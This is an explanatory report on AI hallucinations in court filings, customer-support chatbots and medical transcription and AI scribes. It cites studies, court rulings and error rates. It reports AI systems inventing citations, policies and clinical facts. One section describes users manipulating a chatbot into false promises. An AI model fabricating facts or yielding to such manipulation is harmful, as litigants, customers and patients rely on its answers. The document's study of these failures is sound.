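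Part of the decline may disappear as more cases are added. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database listed only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found some 230 older decisions since then. The latest quarters will probably grow in the same way, and 86 more cases would bring the third quarter level with the first. However, the daily additions include these late finds and have also slowed, so a real decline is likely unless Charlotin has spent less time searching.

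### More errors or more use

The number of decisions depends on four things:

decisions = F × a × e × d

Here F is the number of filings, a is the share prepared with AI, e is the share of AI-prepared filings that reach the court with a false citation, and d is the share of those that a court notices and writes about. Nobody has measured all four, and Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-prepared filings went unchallenged. So the database can't give an error rate.

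By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Models improved over that period, so they can hardly have become fifteen times more likely to invent a case. Most of the increase must have come from wider use of AI and from judges and opponents who had learned to look for invented citations. The share e may still have risen somewhat, because it depends on checking as well as on the model, and people who started using AI in 2025 may have checked less than the early enthusiasts did.

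Use of AI in legal work has probably not fallen in 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If court decisions about false citations fell while use grew, then either fewer filings contain false citations, which better models would explain, or courts notice fewer of them. Courts could be noticing fewer because the errors have shifted from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which are harder to spot.

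### Who files them, and with what

People who represent themselves account for most of the American cases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reports 160 such cases in the database as of October 2025, compared with 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. A year later, Vaquill counted 885 and 587. Self-represented people accounted for about 60 percent both times.

Pfefferkorn then examined the 114 cases involving lawyers one by one. Half of the 129 firms and government offices involved were solo practices, and another 40 percent were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the faulty document in 56 percent of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31 percent. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six, Claude in five, and LexisNexis's tools in three.

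These figures don't show that small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn did not compare them with the number of small firms that go to court or use AI. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, since several people tend to read each brief. ChatGPT's lead may only reflect its popularity. Vaquill's larger count looks similar. Of 117 lawyers' cases that named a tool, about 57 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers.

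The lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT directly, so their mistake was over-reliance by end users, not misjudgment by a developer. Some end users may not even have chosen to consult a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a British crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search.

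Lawyers who use a legal research product can misjudge the product as well as the model. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how nonexistent authorities got into eight filings by outside counsel for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who used the AI platform wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations. If she had been right, skipping her own check would have been less reckless, though still risky.

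### What the legal research products got wrong

Magesh and colleagues tested whether AI products built for lawyers matched their makers' claims. They chose Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not pick the questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on the place or the date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. A fourth person, who had not seen the first three graders' marks, regraded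 48 answers and agreed with the earlier marks on 85.4 percent of them.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
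|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Just over 17% | Nearly half |

Overall, Ask Practical Law AI made no more errors than Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a full answer. It searched articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not cases and statutes. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to contain a false statement.

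LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, so the products did better than a model without documents. The comparison may slightly overstate their advantage, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, and a model with that instruction is less likely to answer that it doesn't know.

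Many of the errors were serious. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to the Supreme Court, which had decided the opposite. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is impossible. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues give three reasons why retrieval is difficult in law. A legal question may have no single document that answers it. A passage can closely resemble the question and still come from the wrong state or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled. And the model has to combine facts and rulings from several documents, which requires background knowledge that the documents don't state.

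A long answer counted toward these rates if it contained even one false sentence, so a rate of 33 percent does not mean that a third of the citations were false. Most of the errors that the study describes concern real cases. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points. Some of the questions probed known weaknesses, but the products did best on those with false premises and worse on the kinds that lawyers normally ask.

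### "Hallucination-free" marketing

The makers had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had assured lawyers that its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

It isn't clear that the companies believed their error rates were low. Magesh and colleagues found that the companies meant different things by "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any answer that sounded plausible but was completely false. The LexisNexis promise was true in the narrowest sense, since the links led to real documents. But a lawyer could easily take "hallucination-free" to mean that the answer was right.

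Thomson Reuters responded to the study in a statement on 24 May 2024 (infoDOCKET, 2024). The first version had tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool, which Thomson Reuters sold to law firms but did not generally offer to researchers. Magesh and colleagues ran their questions on that tool between 23 and 27 May. The revised study, released a week after the first, was worse for the company because the Westlaw tool gave false information 33 percent of the time, as the journalist Lerner reported.

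For LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin later went through old versions of the companies' websites. He found that the vendors had disputed parts of the study but not its main finding, that their products sometimes hallucinated. LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" citations and removed its opening paragraph. A lawyer who had quoted that paragraph to a court in his defence was fined $3,500. Other companies moved to the slogan "trust but verify". Harvey, a legal AI startup that had not overclaimed, published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

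The companies may have misjudged their products, but the edits are equally consistent with marketing that claimed more than the engineers would have. The Thomson Reuters article that made the bold claim also advised lawyers to check the sources, so at least some people at the company knew that errors remained. In either case, the lawyers who believed the claims misjudged the products.

Charlotin also considers the 2024 results outdated and says that today's tools are much better. He is probably right, but he offers no new test of the same products, and he calls it foolish to believe that models never hallucinate. The best evidence on current products comes from individual cases.

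The clearest example is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his prison sentence, filed two briefs with false quotations. The judges grew suspicious because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Thomson Reuters' AI platform. Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel for a first draft. He then worked on the main draft for six hours without catching three quotations that appeared in no legal source. The cases he cited were real, but the briefs misdescribed two of them. One brief said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

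*Farris* shows a current product from a major legal publisher attributing invented words to real cases, but not how often CoCounsel makes such errors. It also differs from the 2024 test, in which researchers asked questions and did not request whole briefs. By then Thomson Reuters had stopped claiming that CoCounsel didn't hallucinate and was telling users to verify everything. The court cited Magesh and colleagues and held Howe responsible. It denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline.

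### Why fines and publicity did not prevent it

When *Mata* made the news in 2023, Willison hoped it would teach lawyers not to make the same mistake. By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), which fined a lawyer $2,500 for an AI-drafted brief, saw no sign that the problem was easing.

Most of the people involved represent themselves and have no law licence, so they can't be professionally disciplined. Judges also tend to be gentler with them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases with sanctions or warnings in a year. Six involved people without lawyers, and no non-lawyer received a big fine. Some of these litigants use AI because they can't afford a lawyer, and they can't afford paid legal databases either.

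Fines for lawyers are often small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. If checking a brief takes three hours and a lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour, the check costs $600, and a $3,000 fine alone would justify it only if the chance of being caught with a false citation exceeded 20 percent. The possible loss is much larger, as it includes the lawyer's reputation, perhaps the client's case, and sometimes a far bigger bill, up to $110,204 in Vaquill's count. But a lawyer who believes that the tool never invents anything sees no risk and will skip the check whatever the penalty. Larger fines work on lawyers who know the risk and ignore it. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) may be such a case, since the court found that a federal prosecutor had knowingly submitted an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations.

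Judges agree that lawyers have a duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish those who don't, according to the law firm Kegler Brown, which compared *Farris* with another federal appeals decision from the same week. Pfefferkorn points to heavy workloads in small practices and notes that some lawyers seem never to have seen the news stories. She wants every court to require lawyers to declare that they understand AI makes mistakes, though she expects some to sign and still file a faulty brief.

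### What a model provider could have seen

A model provider with access to the text could have noticed people asking for case law when no legal documents were attached. OpenAI runs the whole ChatGPT product, so it can tell whether an answer came from a search or only from the model. With a developer's legal assistant, the provider could see a system prompt about legal research and an answer full of citations, but no retrieved cases. If the platform that State Farm's lawyer used had no access to a legal database, its requests would have looked like this while she believed it was searching Westlaw.

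The provider could even have checked some answers before the user saw them. American court decisions are public record, unlike a shop's policy on sale returns, and the Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare citations such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* with real court records.

That would have caught the six cases in *Mata* but probably not the errors in *Farris*, where the cases existed and the user had uploaded real court documents. Software that only looked for missing documents would have treated such a request as well supported. Catching the false quotations would have required comparing each one with the full text of the opinion, and catching the misdescribed rulings would have required a reader who understood them.

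## Chatbots that state false policies and make promises

When a support chatbot invents a refund rule, the customer can't check it the way they could look up a court case, because only the company knows its own rules. The answer also comes from the company's own website or email address, so it carries the same authority as a real policy, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out.

### How a gap becomes a policy

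The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, and published the judgment, which quotes answers from the chatbot on Aesthetify's website. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether the two doctors who run the company, Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor has completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

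Aesthetify told the court that the bot drew only on the company's own website texts and FAQs, which a contractor had loaded into a searchable database. None of those texts called the two doctors specialists, but the website did advertise that other doctors, some of whom had since left, held specialist titles. A search for passages about Rick, Nick and specialists would probably have returned text about the two doctors and their qualified colleagues. It was very unlikely to return a statement that the two lacked the title, because companies don't write web pages about qualifications their managers don't have. The model had to infer the answer from these passages, and saying that the two were specialists fit a sales website better than saying they weren't.

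Most company documents have gaps of this kind. A returns page may list the goods that customers can send back without mentioning mattresses. An employee who notices the gap can ask a colleague, but a model produces a likely continuation of the text, and the likely answer to a question about returning a mattress is a typical return rule with a time limit in days. Developers can instruct a model to admit when the documents lack the answer, as Fasolino did, but each such reply leaves a customer without the help that companies install support bots to provide.

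In Cursor's case, probably no document explained why customers were being logged out when they switched devices. "Sam" blamed a login policy. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces a report in The Register in which Anysphere's cofounder Michael Truell said the company was investigating a recent security change. The cause turned out to be a race condition (a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first) that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. So when customers first wrote in, the company apparently didn't know why they were losing access. A device limit was a plausible explanation, since many software subscriptions have one.

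Some customers reportedly cancelled. Anysphere refunded the developer who had raised the problem. It also began to label AI replies to support emails, so customers can see that AI wrote them, but labelling doesn't make the replies accurate. Truell described the bot as a first filter for those emails, but he didn't explain what the company had expected it to do with a question it couldn't answer. Anysphere did not reply when Goldman asked for comment.

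A model provider with the text of these conversations could not have known that the answers were false, but in Aesthetify's case it could have seen that none of the retrieved passages supported the chatbot's answer of yes. Software can check for that mismatch without any information about the doctors.

### New York City's chatbot

Sometimes a chatbot gives the wrong answer even when it has the right information. New York City began piloting a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners deal with the city government, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the bot ran on Microsoft's AI service and that the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

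In March 2024 the news sites The Markup and THE CITY found that New York City's MyCity chatbot advised businesses to break the law. It answered that a shop could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless stores in 2020, and that an employer could take a share of workers' tips. According to Wilkins in Futurism, the bot based the answer about tips on information it had just given, but that information did not support the answer.

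The page had always warned that the bot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the investigation, the city called the bot "a beta product" and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). It then extended the bot to city services in general in March 2025, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*.

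Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said the bot had cost around half a million dollars when he announced that he would scrap it. StateScoop wrote that its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken the bot down by 4 February 2026.

At launch, the city seems to have believed that answers based on official pages would be trustworthy. After March 2024 it could no longer fully believe this, so keeping the bot online for almost two more years was at least partly a choice. The city may still have underestimated how often the bot was wrong. But it also had less to lose than the people it advised, since a business that followed bad advice risked a fine and its workers risked losing their tips. The new warnings made the bot less useful without making it more accurate, because business owners would use it to find out what the law requires and were now told not to rely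 on it for that.

### Whether the company has to honour the answer

The best-known case of a chatbot stating a false policy may not involve a language model. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and the airline refused to refund the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

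On 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false information, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

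The tribunal did not establish what kind of program the chatbot was, because Air Canada gave it no information about that. The chatbot gave the advice almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman cites a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that the airline had not used AI to develop the bot. If that is right, an employee may have written the incorrect advice. Articles about AI hallucinations often cite the case, but it would then show that companies are responsible for what their chatbots say, not that anyone misjudged a model.

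The Moffatt decision is also a weak precedent. In a message to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, mentioning contract terms but not submitting them. Sookman thinks the airline might have argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent, by showing how it had trained and tested the bot. On that view, a company that measures its bot's error rate before launch improves its legal position even if the bot later makes a mistake.

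The Aesthetify ruling, which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm issued on 12 May 2026, makes it harder for companies to avoid liability. The judges treated the bot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct under German unfair competition law, so it didn't matter whether the company had been careless. The company was liable even though a contractor had built the bot. Aesthetify must pay €260 in costs to the consumer association and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

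The court nevertheless examined and rejected the company's belief that nobody could have foreseen the error because the source texts were correct. It reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have foreseen the question and the possible hallucination. It added that the error had been easy to fix. After the complaint, Aesthetify's contractor instructed the bot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist) and added a filter that removed the word from answers. The filter probably also blocks true statements about the clinic's real specialists and might miss the same false claim in other words, but the company could have installed it before launch.

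Aesthetify also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes. The judges saw no evidence for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They cited no study, but the public survey described earlier is consistent with their view. The judges remarked that a company would probably not have installed the bot if it expected customers to distrust it.

The ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their bots tell customers. The firm knew of no similar American decision when it wrote. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm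 autonomously. They can still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, so a developer's tests could matter there too.

### Google's AI Overviews

Unlike Aesthetify, Google cannot claim that it did not understand the model, because it makes the model, builds the search engine and shows the answers to the public. In January 2026 a search for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" returned an AI Overview, the summary Google shows with its search results. The overview described the company as known for dubious business practices and listed subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

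The publisher and a subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) banned Google from repeating most of the claims. The ruling became widely known in June.

German courts have long held that a search engine normally has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation, because a list of links just helps people find what others have written. The Munich judges held that this rule did not apply to the overviews, which were Google's own statements. The overviews had their own wording and structure, and above all they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges also noted that the publishers could not have sued the owners of those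 pages, who had never made the claims.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true but ruled that a chance to disprove a statement does not generally excuse whoever made it. German press law similarly protects people against a false headline, even if the article inside corrects it, because many readers see only the front page. The court added that the overviews would lose much of their use if people had to check every link. In its response, quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google still maintained that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate and that people can verify them.

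If Google knew roughly how often its overviews were wrong and showed them anyway, it did not misjudge the model. An analysis by the startup Oumi for the New York Times, cited by The Decoder, put the overviews' accuracy at 91 percent with Google's Gemini 3 model. A company can rationally accept that many errors when they mostly harm other people, as in the furniture shop's case. The Munich publisher had not used the product. A better estimate of the error rate would not have helped the publisher, but the threat of a €250,000 fine might have, because it makes errors more expensive for Google.

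An average can also hide a misjudgment about one type of question. An accuracy of 91 percent across all searches doesn't show how often Google wrongly calls an honest company a fraud when someone searches for its name and "scam". Google could have foreseen such searches, because its own autocomplete suggested the word. It also had the overview and the linked pages, and the court thought it could have compared them. Software that simply searched the cited article for the publisher's name would have found that it wasn't there.

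The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google can appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on the same answer, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as well as Munich. That conclusion may be premature. The Frankfurt court accepted the principle but dismissed the case because the overview was not false, and the Federal Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI answers. The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich ruling with another German ruling on AI answers and found that the two courts took different approaches.

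### Promises that users extract

Moffatt and the person who questioned Aesthetify's bot asked straightforward questions, and Cursor's customers seem to have done the same. Other users deliberately try to get a chatbot to make a promise. For example, someone could tell the furniture shop's assistant to agree with everything the customer says, then ask it to confirm that the shop will replace any sofa free of charge for life. The false statement would then come from the user's message rather than a gap in the documents.

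The shop probably has a better defence here. A claim like Moffatt's requires reasonable reliance, and a customer who dictated the promise knows it isn't the shop's policy. The Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, because no user had done so in that case.

Honest customers also ask leading questions, such as "I can still return this, can't I?", which invites a yes. Lawyers do the same when they request a case that supports their side. The Munich search was leading too, because it paired the publisher's name with "scam". Both disputed overviews began with "Yes", and Google still lost. Developers therefore can't attribute every error of this kind to manipulation.

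A developer can also overestimate a model's resistance to manipulation, for example by assuming that an instruction never to promise refunds will hold against a determined customer. Developers can guard against this by limiting what the bot can do, which matters more once it can take actions as well as answer questions. Amr Awadallah, whose company sells tools against hallucinations, told Goldman that businesses fear a hallucination combined with a destructive action. If the furniture shop lets its assistant pay refunds, an invented rule costs the shop money before any employee has seen it. A fixed limit in ordinary software, such as no refunds on orders more than 30 days old, would stop the payment whether the model had invented the rule or a customer had talked it into the refund.

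### Passing the customer to a person

From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will require businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to let customers switch from a chatbot to a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that businesses will have 15 minutes to connect the customer or book a callback, and will face fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer-service software, are building the handoff into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging its customers for the bot's part of conversations that a human finishes.

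The law will help customers who can tell that the chatbot isn't helping them, but it will do less for those who receive a clear, false answer, because they have no reason to ask for a person. Moffatt did speak to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of the chatbot's answer, to ask how large the discount would be. The employee quoted a fare of about $380 per flight, but there is no evidence that they mentioned whether passengers could claim the discount after travelling. The revenue threshold also leaves out most small companies. Cursor had annual revenue of about $100 million when its bot invented the login policy.

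### What a test before launch would have found

The table lists the belief each case suggests and a test that could have exposed it. Companies' arguments in court are imperfect evidence of what they believed, since lawyers look for any defence that might work.

| Case | Mistaken belief | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetify | Correct source texts rule out false answers | Ask whether the doctors hold titles that they lack |
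| New York, at launch | Official web pages make the answers trustworthy | Ask about tips, cash payments and other regulated matters, and have a city lawyer grade the answers |
| New York, after March 2024 | A warning makes up for the errors | Show business owners an answer with the warning and ask what they would do next |
| Cursor | Unknown; perhaps that the bot would pass on questions it could not answer | Report a fault that no document mentions |
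| Google | In court, that users will check the links; ignorance of the model is unlikely | Search for reputable companies with the words that autocomplete suggests, and compare the overviews with their sources |
| Air Canada | That a correct page elsewhere is enough; no belief about a model established | Compare each answer with the page it links to |

Such tests can be much smaller than the 300 questions needed to rule out an overall error rate above 1 percent. The bot's errors about Aesthetify's doctors clustered around one subject. It answered all three questions falsely, although the second and third errors may have followed from the first. If one visitor in a hundred asks about the doctors' qualifications, 50 questions drawn at random from real conversations would miss the subject 61 percent of the time. A tester who thought of the subject would probably have needed only one question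 to find the problem.

Aesthetify maintained that it had no reason to expect a false answer about its doctors, and a team that believes this is unlikely to include a question about them in its test. Receptionists and support staff are better placed to write the test questions, because they know what customers ask and which answers are missing from the website.

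## Medical advice and medical records

Medical products built on AI models either write records for clinicians or advise patients. A clinician was at the appointment and can correct a false sentence in the record if they notice it. A patient usually can't tell whether the advice is right, and may be asking a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask.

### Whisper's invented sentences

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022. Developers can use it through OpenAI's API or download its weights. OpenAI warned against using it in "high-risk domains" and in "decision-making contexts" where errors could badly affect outcomes. Medical companies used it anyway. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported for the Associated Press that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started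 using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. The tool transcribes a visit and drafts the clinician's note.

Most transcription software gets some words wrong, but Whisper also adds sentences that nobody spoke. Like a chatbot, it writes one token at a time, and each token has to fit both the audio and the text so far. During a pause, the audio provides little guidance, and the model may continue with words that commonly follow the text it has already written.

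In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often this happened. Schellmann, one of the two reporters, co-wrote the study. The researchers used interviews with people who have aphasia, and with a control group, from a research archive called AphasiaBank. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips, which averaged ten seconds, and ran them through Whisper's API in April and May 2023. The text Whisper invented tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, and checked those by hand.

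Whisper had invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 percent. The rate was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2 percent for the control group. The researchers judged 38 percent of the faulty transcripts harmful. Some contained violence or stereotypes, and others contained made-up names, family relationships or health conditions. About 8 percent of the faulty transcripts contained phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which Whisper probably learned from video subtitles.

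The speakers in these recordings retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. None of the audio came from a doctor's visit, so 1.4 percent is not an error rate for medical notes. It is probably too low even for these recordings, because the method missed any invented text that came out the same both times.

The results also describe a model from 2023. By that December, after an update, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3 percent of clips that contained no speech. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper remains in wide use, and developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts, which can give those models the same fault.

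### Nabla's reply

On 28 October 2024, two days after the story, Nabla (2024) replied that it knew about Whisper's limitations and had designed its product to account for them. It had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical audio. Its software also splits each draft note into single facts, and a language model checks each fact against the transcript and the information it has about the patient before the clinician reviews the note.

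The automatic check should catch facts that the note-writing model makes up. It is much less useful against the fault reported in the news, in which the speech model adds a sentence to the transcript, because any fact drawn from that sentence will match the transcript.

A recording would show what was said during the visit, but Nabla does not keep one by default. It argues that storing audio of every visit would create more privacy problems than it would solve, and it lets clinicians save the audio of individual visits if their employer and the patient agree. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla responds that clinicians review the note soon after the visit, while they still remember it. This is a reasonable way to catch an invented diagnosis, but a clinician who has seen twenty patients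 may not remember whether one of them said "two weeks" or "three".

Nabla then ran the 187 clips through its own model and reported on 30 October that it had found no invented text. This shows that its training had removed the failures that the researchers had found in Whisper, but not how often the new model fails. The researchers had picked those clips because Whisper made mistakes on them, and a different model may make mistakes on other clips. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies also invented no text on the same clips. To catch new mistakes in their own follow-up, Koenecke and colleagues had also rerun 250 random clips, and they found one new invention. Nabla reported no test on a random sample of medical visits.

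Nabla also said that it had processed 9 million visits and that none of the nearly 10,000 physicians it had heard from had reported hallucination as a significant issue. However, physicians could not have reported hallucinations they didn't notice.

None of this shows that Nabla misjudged Whisper, because the company knew that the model invented sentences and kept several safeguards. It gave no error rate for finished notes, so it is unknown whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI couldn't find out either, because a company that runs its own version of downloaded weights doesn't send OpenAI its recordings. Other developers did send it recordings. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* names Hint Health, which added Whisper's API to its app so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations. OpenAI's warning applied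 to both companies, but neither could learn from it which safeguards would be enough.

### How often AI scribes get notes wrong

Products like Nabla's are now called AI scribes, and several newer studies have counted their errors. At the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteer physicians used one to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts, usually on the same day. They found accidental omissions in 18 percent, invented information in 11.5 percent, and in 5.3 percent an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan.

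Of the 960 notes with editing records from the vendor, physicians left 14.9 percent unchanged. If serious errors were as common in unchanged notes as in edited ones, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a potentially serious error and no edits. The true number is probably lower, because physicians are most likely to leave a note alone when it is right. But a physician who edits a note may still leave an error in.

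Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in June and August 2026. The consultations included recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, American clinic visits, and scenarios written by the researchers. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived this check in 31.3 percent of the notes. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still described the rash in an examination section.

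The scribes had no access to patient records, though some hospitals would have provided it. Access might have prevented the invented identities and dates, and excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8 percent. Two clinicians checked 33 of the remaining errors and agreed with all but one.

However, the rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues reran part of the review with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that the reviewing model confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error. Their headline rate of one note in three is close to the lower figure, so it reflects a strict standard.

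Other published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Two of the figures below come from studies that Fox and colleagues cite, and one comes from a table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

| What the researchers counted | Share with an error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in model-written notes with invented content, marked by 50 doctors | 1.47% | Vendor-affiliated study cited by Fox and colleagues |
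| Clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with invented content | 2 of 100; omissions in 25 of 100 | Cited in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* |
| Draft notes in which the treating physician found invented content | 11.5% | Taylor and colleagues |
| Notes with invented content, in a vendor's test of its own product | 31%, compared with 20% for physicians' own notes | Cited by Fox and colleagues |
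| Notes with any confirmed error, three commercial scribes | 31.3% | Fox and colleagues |

The figures in the first and last rows are closer than they look. If each sentence has a 1.47 percent chance of containing something invented, a 30-sentence note has a 36 percent chance of containing at least one invention, assuming the errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower that share. But a hospital that reads "1.47 percent" as a rate per note would still greatly underestimate how many of its notes contain an error. The fourth row shows that physicians' notes contain errors too, so a scribe's error rate means little without theirs for comparison.

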